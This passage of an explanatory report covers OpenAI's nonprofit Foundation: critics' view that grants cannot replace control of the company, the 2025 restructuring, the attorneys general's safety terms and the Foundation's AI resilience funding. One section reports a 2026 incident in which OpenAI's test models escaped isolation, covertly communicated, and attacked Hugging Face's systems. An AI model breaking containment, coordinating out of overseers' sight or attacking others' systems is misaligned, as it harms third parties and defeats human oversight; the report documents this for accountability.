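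More money would not satisfy some critics, because they object to who makes the Foundation's decisions. Catherine Bracy, who leads the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Orson Aguilar of EyesOnOpenAI asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". In June 2026, the Foundation's board still overlapped almost completely with the company's, and the Foundation had no executive director of its own.

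Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has argued that the close tie is an advantage because the Foundation's stake, and so the money for grants, grows when the company does well. Supporters can point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a very profitable company and spends its share of the gains on research and health. However, that foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, regular grants. The money for grants would also shrink if OpenAI's value fell, which is why EyesOnOpenAI planned to press the Foundation to diversify.

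The Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had joined its board, and that David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined "OpenAI's boards". The new directors may bring new views, but any who sit on both boards do not reduce the overlap.

Critics also objected to how OpenAI treated other nonprofits. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI looked for links between him and several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, by subpoenaing their internal messages about organizing and funding. The nonprofits' leaders saw this as intimidation. OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Chronicle of Philanthropy for its January 2026 article, which also covered the subpoenas.

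PICO California's experience suggests that criticism did not disqualify an applicant. McKellar said the network would stay in the coalition after taking the grant and keep pushing the Foundation to give more. But PICO is only one grantee, and charities have good reason to speak carefully about a funder that may give again. There seem to be no public reports of organizations refusing to apply, though a group that stayed away on principle might not have said so.

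## Why did critics say this had little to do with AI safety?

OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its strongest tool was control of a company trying to build AGI. When OpenAI announced the commission in April 2025, it was planning to give up that control and turn the nonprofit into a large charity. People worried about AI safety objected that grants to schools and clinics, however good, could not make up for losing that control.

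### Why money could not replace control

The journalist Garrison Lovely collected the main versions of this argument that month in Obsolete. Critics started from the nonprofit's purpose, which is to make AGI turn out well rather than to do good in general. They reasoned that this depends a lot on the people who decide how to test a powerful model, when to release it and whether to stop. A nonprofit that controls the company can overrule those people, while a donor can only try to persuade them. On this view, a nonprofit that trades control for money becomes less able to achieve its purpose, even if it spends the money well.

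A former OpenAI employee, whom Lovely did not name, compared OpenAI's nonprofit to a hypothetical one in 1943 that had a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project and a mission to ensure that nuclear technology benefits humanity. "For what amount of money should you sell that interest?" the former employee asked. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, agreed that no sum would help OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did.

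His colleague Rose Chan Loui said the commission confirmed that OpenAI wanted to make the nonprofit "a typical corporate foundation". She thought such a foundation could do a lot of good, but that OpenAI was changing the nonprofit's purpose and would need to go to court to justify that. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who backed Elon Musk's legal challenge to the restructuring, told Obsolete that the real question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. He said the commission's announcement did nothing to address that.

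The former employee also accused OpenAI of "pandering" to California, arguing that most nonprofits don't care about AI safety and that the state's attorney general presumably knew little about it, so a promise of money for science and education might win them over. This was a guess about other people's motives and knowledge. The part about the attorney general looks weak in hindsight, because six months later his office and Delaware's obtained detailed safety terms from OpenAI.

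These critics and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wanted somewhat different things. The coalition strongly emphasized a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The former employee wanted to take fair value "off the table", because focusing on it meant treating the restructuring as an ordinary corporate deal. A very high price for the nonprofit's control would have met one of the coalition's main demands without addressing the safety objection.

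The Manhattan Project analogy has two weak points. First, no rival was close to building a bomb in 1943, but OpenAI has several strong competitors. Second, control of OpenAI can keep only OpenAI's dangerous models off the market, whereas money spent on defenses against engineered diseases could help no matter which company's model a criminal used.

The value of control also depends on the directors' willingness to use it. Markov told the court that OpenAI's charter had been "a smokescreen" that provided no real check on the company's growth. If Markov was right, the nonprofit was giving up less in practice than the analogy implies. But unless the nonprofit sold its legal power, future directors could still use it even if earlier ones had not, and an attorney general could press them to do so.

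### Was the commission the right target?

The commissioners had a good defense of their work, since OpenAI had asked them about philanthropy and not about how to oversee its models. That defense does not address the criticism from Markov and Chan Loui, who faulted OpenAI for asking about philanthropy while the question of control was still open.

The commission heard from people who worried about advanced AI. Its list of contributors includes the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development. It also includes two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain, which criticized the restructuring. The commissioners therefore had access to people who could explain the case for control, but they never mentioned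 a power to stop a model.

Many of the unions, tenants' groups and health organizations the commission consulted would also object to a definition of safety that covers only extreme dangers. Their members already see it as a safety problem when an automated decision takes away someone's job or home. Others also define safety broadly. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, and the OpenAI Foundation includes AI's effects on young people in its risk program.

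That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't weaken the argument that the nonprofit should control the company. A grant to a tenants' group cannot change how a company builds or releases its models, whether people fear evictions or a pandemic. Someone who cares mainly about present harms has just as much reason to want a nonprofit that can overrule the company.

### What survived the change of plan

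The critics attacked a plan that OpenAI partly abandoned in May 2025, when it promised the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), published in November, compared the result with both the December 2024 plan and the old structure. One of its authors had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

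Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board managed the whole business. Now the public benefit corporation has its own board, and the nonprofit controls it through special shares that let it appoint and remove the directors. This control is weaker than running the company directly, because the nonprofit must find directors who will put the mission first and replace them if they don't.

Not For Private Gain saw two problems with this power. First, the two boards had almost the same members. If those members are mainly loyal to the company, they are unlikely to dismiss themselves for neglecting the mission, and the group wrote that the power would then be "effectively meaningless". Second, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

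The second problem looks smaller than the first for now. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the ordinary shares at the time of the restructuring. If it voted them all against a removal, the removal would need the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to pass. But the nonprofit's percentage could fall as OpenAI issues new shares.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's license, which left open the possibility of never selling it. The nonprofit also lost its claim on profits above a cap. In return, it received its block of shares and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

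Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed when caution might be better for the public. The concern is reasonable because the same board oversees safety and would have a much larger grant budget if the company grew quickly. Besides failing to replace the nonprofit's control, the money could weaken the control it still has, a problem the April critics did not raise.

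### The safety terms of October 2025

The two attorneys general settled the main questions about safety in their agreements with OpenAI. They required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not profits, in decisions about safety and security. The rule does not cover other areas where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

They also kept the Safety and Security Committee, a group of nonprofit directors that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit has a right to access the company's employees and information about its research and models.

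Other terms let the attorneys general watch what happens:

- Senior company executives must be available to meet their offices at least every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any deal that would reduce the nonprofit's rights over the company.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

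The company also had to adopt OpenAI's charter, including its promise to help a safety-conscious rival, which the commission had left out. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise was missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

The group considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. It regarded the committee's approval rights as the most important gain, but was less sure that the committee would use them, partly because a September 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers is not public.

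### Did the oversight work in its first year?

In November 2025 the group named five things to watch for. Its update, Not For Private Gain (2026), came out in September, shortly before the nonprofit appointed a new director. The table shows the position in September.

| What to watch for | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards keep their two roles apart | No public account of how they do it |
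| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, appointed on September 9 |
| An independent chief executive for the nonprofit | No chief executive |
| Staff and money for the safety committee | No public sign of dedicated staff |
| More openness with the public | First annual report not yet published |

Some evidence suggests that the committee does more than approve what the company wants. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, though it did not know when or why the committee had acted.

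The group was mainly worried about an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on July 4, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. It did not realize its own models were behind the attack until about a week had passed.

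Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided this, and therefore rated it "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The cautious wording is right because, although the incident shows serious failures of supervision, carelessness by staff doesn't prove that directors put profit first, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard before the attack.

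The group reviewed 20 commitments and rated none as definitely broken. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, and three as potentially broken, including the promises to give the nonprofit enough resources and to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board. For the other four, it found partial compliance or could not yet tell.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the criticism by then. On August 18 it said it would adopt new safeguards, update its Preparedness Framework (its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release) and slow its training in the meantime. It also said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain credited these steps but objected that the framework should have been ready beforehand. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, and it contained no safeguards for models with the most dangerous level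 of ability. Meanwhile, the company had preliminarily found that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking.

Christiano's appointment met one of the group's requests. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. If so, he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director the attorneys general required by late October. He also joined the safety committee, which gives it another member with technical expertise but does not solve its apparent lack of staff.

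Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony in the Musk case that closely fits Chan Loui's prediction. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal role. But he didn't mention that the attorneys general had made the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety.

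### Following the safety money

At the restructuring, OpenAI also announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". It did not say how the nonprofit would divide the money between the two. That December, The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that OpenAI also had not said how quickly the nonprofit would spend it.

According to OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, an undated job advertisement, the Foundation's March 2026 pledge of at least $1 billion in a year covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs, and some of it counts toward the $25 billion. Even if all of it counted, spending the $25 billion at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. Not For Private Gain found the pace surprisingly slow for an organization whose leaders expect AGI soon. Altman had said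 he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead the AI resilience program. He explained its approach in the spring of 2026. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considered this critical but now saw it as "only one part of the puzzle". He compared AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code. The program has four areas:

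- preventing, detecting and defending against engineered pandemics
- protecting critical computer systems, especially those of organizations with little money for security
- making AI models themselves safer, through independent testing and alignment research
- studying how AI affects young people

This is the best reply to the April critics because it explains how money can help where control of one company can't. Better outbreak detection would help no matter who built the model behind an attack. The argument still supports both funding and control, because independent testers can report that a model is dangerous, but the safety committee has to stop OpenAI from releasing it.

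Zaremba wrote that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would announce them soon. That is more than the People-First AI Fund awarded in its two years combined. But Zaremba named no recipients and did not say how much each of the four areas would receive, so the share for model safety is unknown. The grants are not announced in any of the ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page, which run past the October 2026 fund awards. The Foundation has been more open about its health funding. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described projects the Foundation would support.

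One recipient has come forward: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. It received $17.2 million to expand its system for detecting outbreaks early. The grant raised concern about SecureBio's independence because it also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio said the money was restricted to its detection work and that a separate team, with its own leadership and budget, evaluates models. It also said it had made clear that the grant would not influence its statements about any company's models.

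Model safety grants will be harder to protect in this way. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the Foundation's plans laudable if carried out well, but warned that the Foundation might avoid research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models and cost the company money. Under the arrangement described in the Foundation's advertisement, staff recommend safety grants to the Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the company's. The Foundation was still looking for the program's "founding grantmaker" when it posted the advertisement, so this work was at an early stage.

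OpenAI funds some AI safety work itself. It announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for independent research, and presented the grant as coming from the company, not the Foundation.

### Did any of this come from the commission?

The commission had asked the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and adversarial testing, and the Foundation now has a program for both. This is weak evidence that the commission influenced the Foundation, because safety researchers had wanted money for such work long before the commission existed. Zaremba does not mention the commission or the fund, and thanks none of the five commissioners in his acknowledgments. The only explicit link is in an AI-generated article from December 2026 on the Chinese site Sina. The article cites the plan OpenAI published at its October 2025 restructuring,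 and describes work on AI resilience as drawing on the fund and the commission's recommendations. If that is accurate, OpenAI itself made the connection, but the article does not specify which recommendations OpenAI would use.

The commission may have influenced the nonprofit's later focus on AI resilience. OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not mention AI safety among the nonprofit's fields of work, but by October 2025 AI resilience was one of its two main areas. The commission reported between those dates. In the same months, however, the attorneys general were negotiating safety terms, and former employees and safety groups were campaigning in public. Any of them could have prompted the change.

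The commission's influence on the legal terms is also hard to find. It had asked for the attorneys general to keep overseeing OpenAI, and they did, but they had begun their inquiries before the commission existed, and their terms go far beyond its report. Not For Private Gain thanked the attorneys general and their staff, EyesOnOpenAI, former OpenAI employees and the signers of its own open letter for improving the outcome, but did not name the commission.
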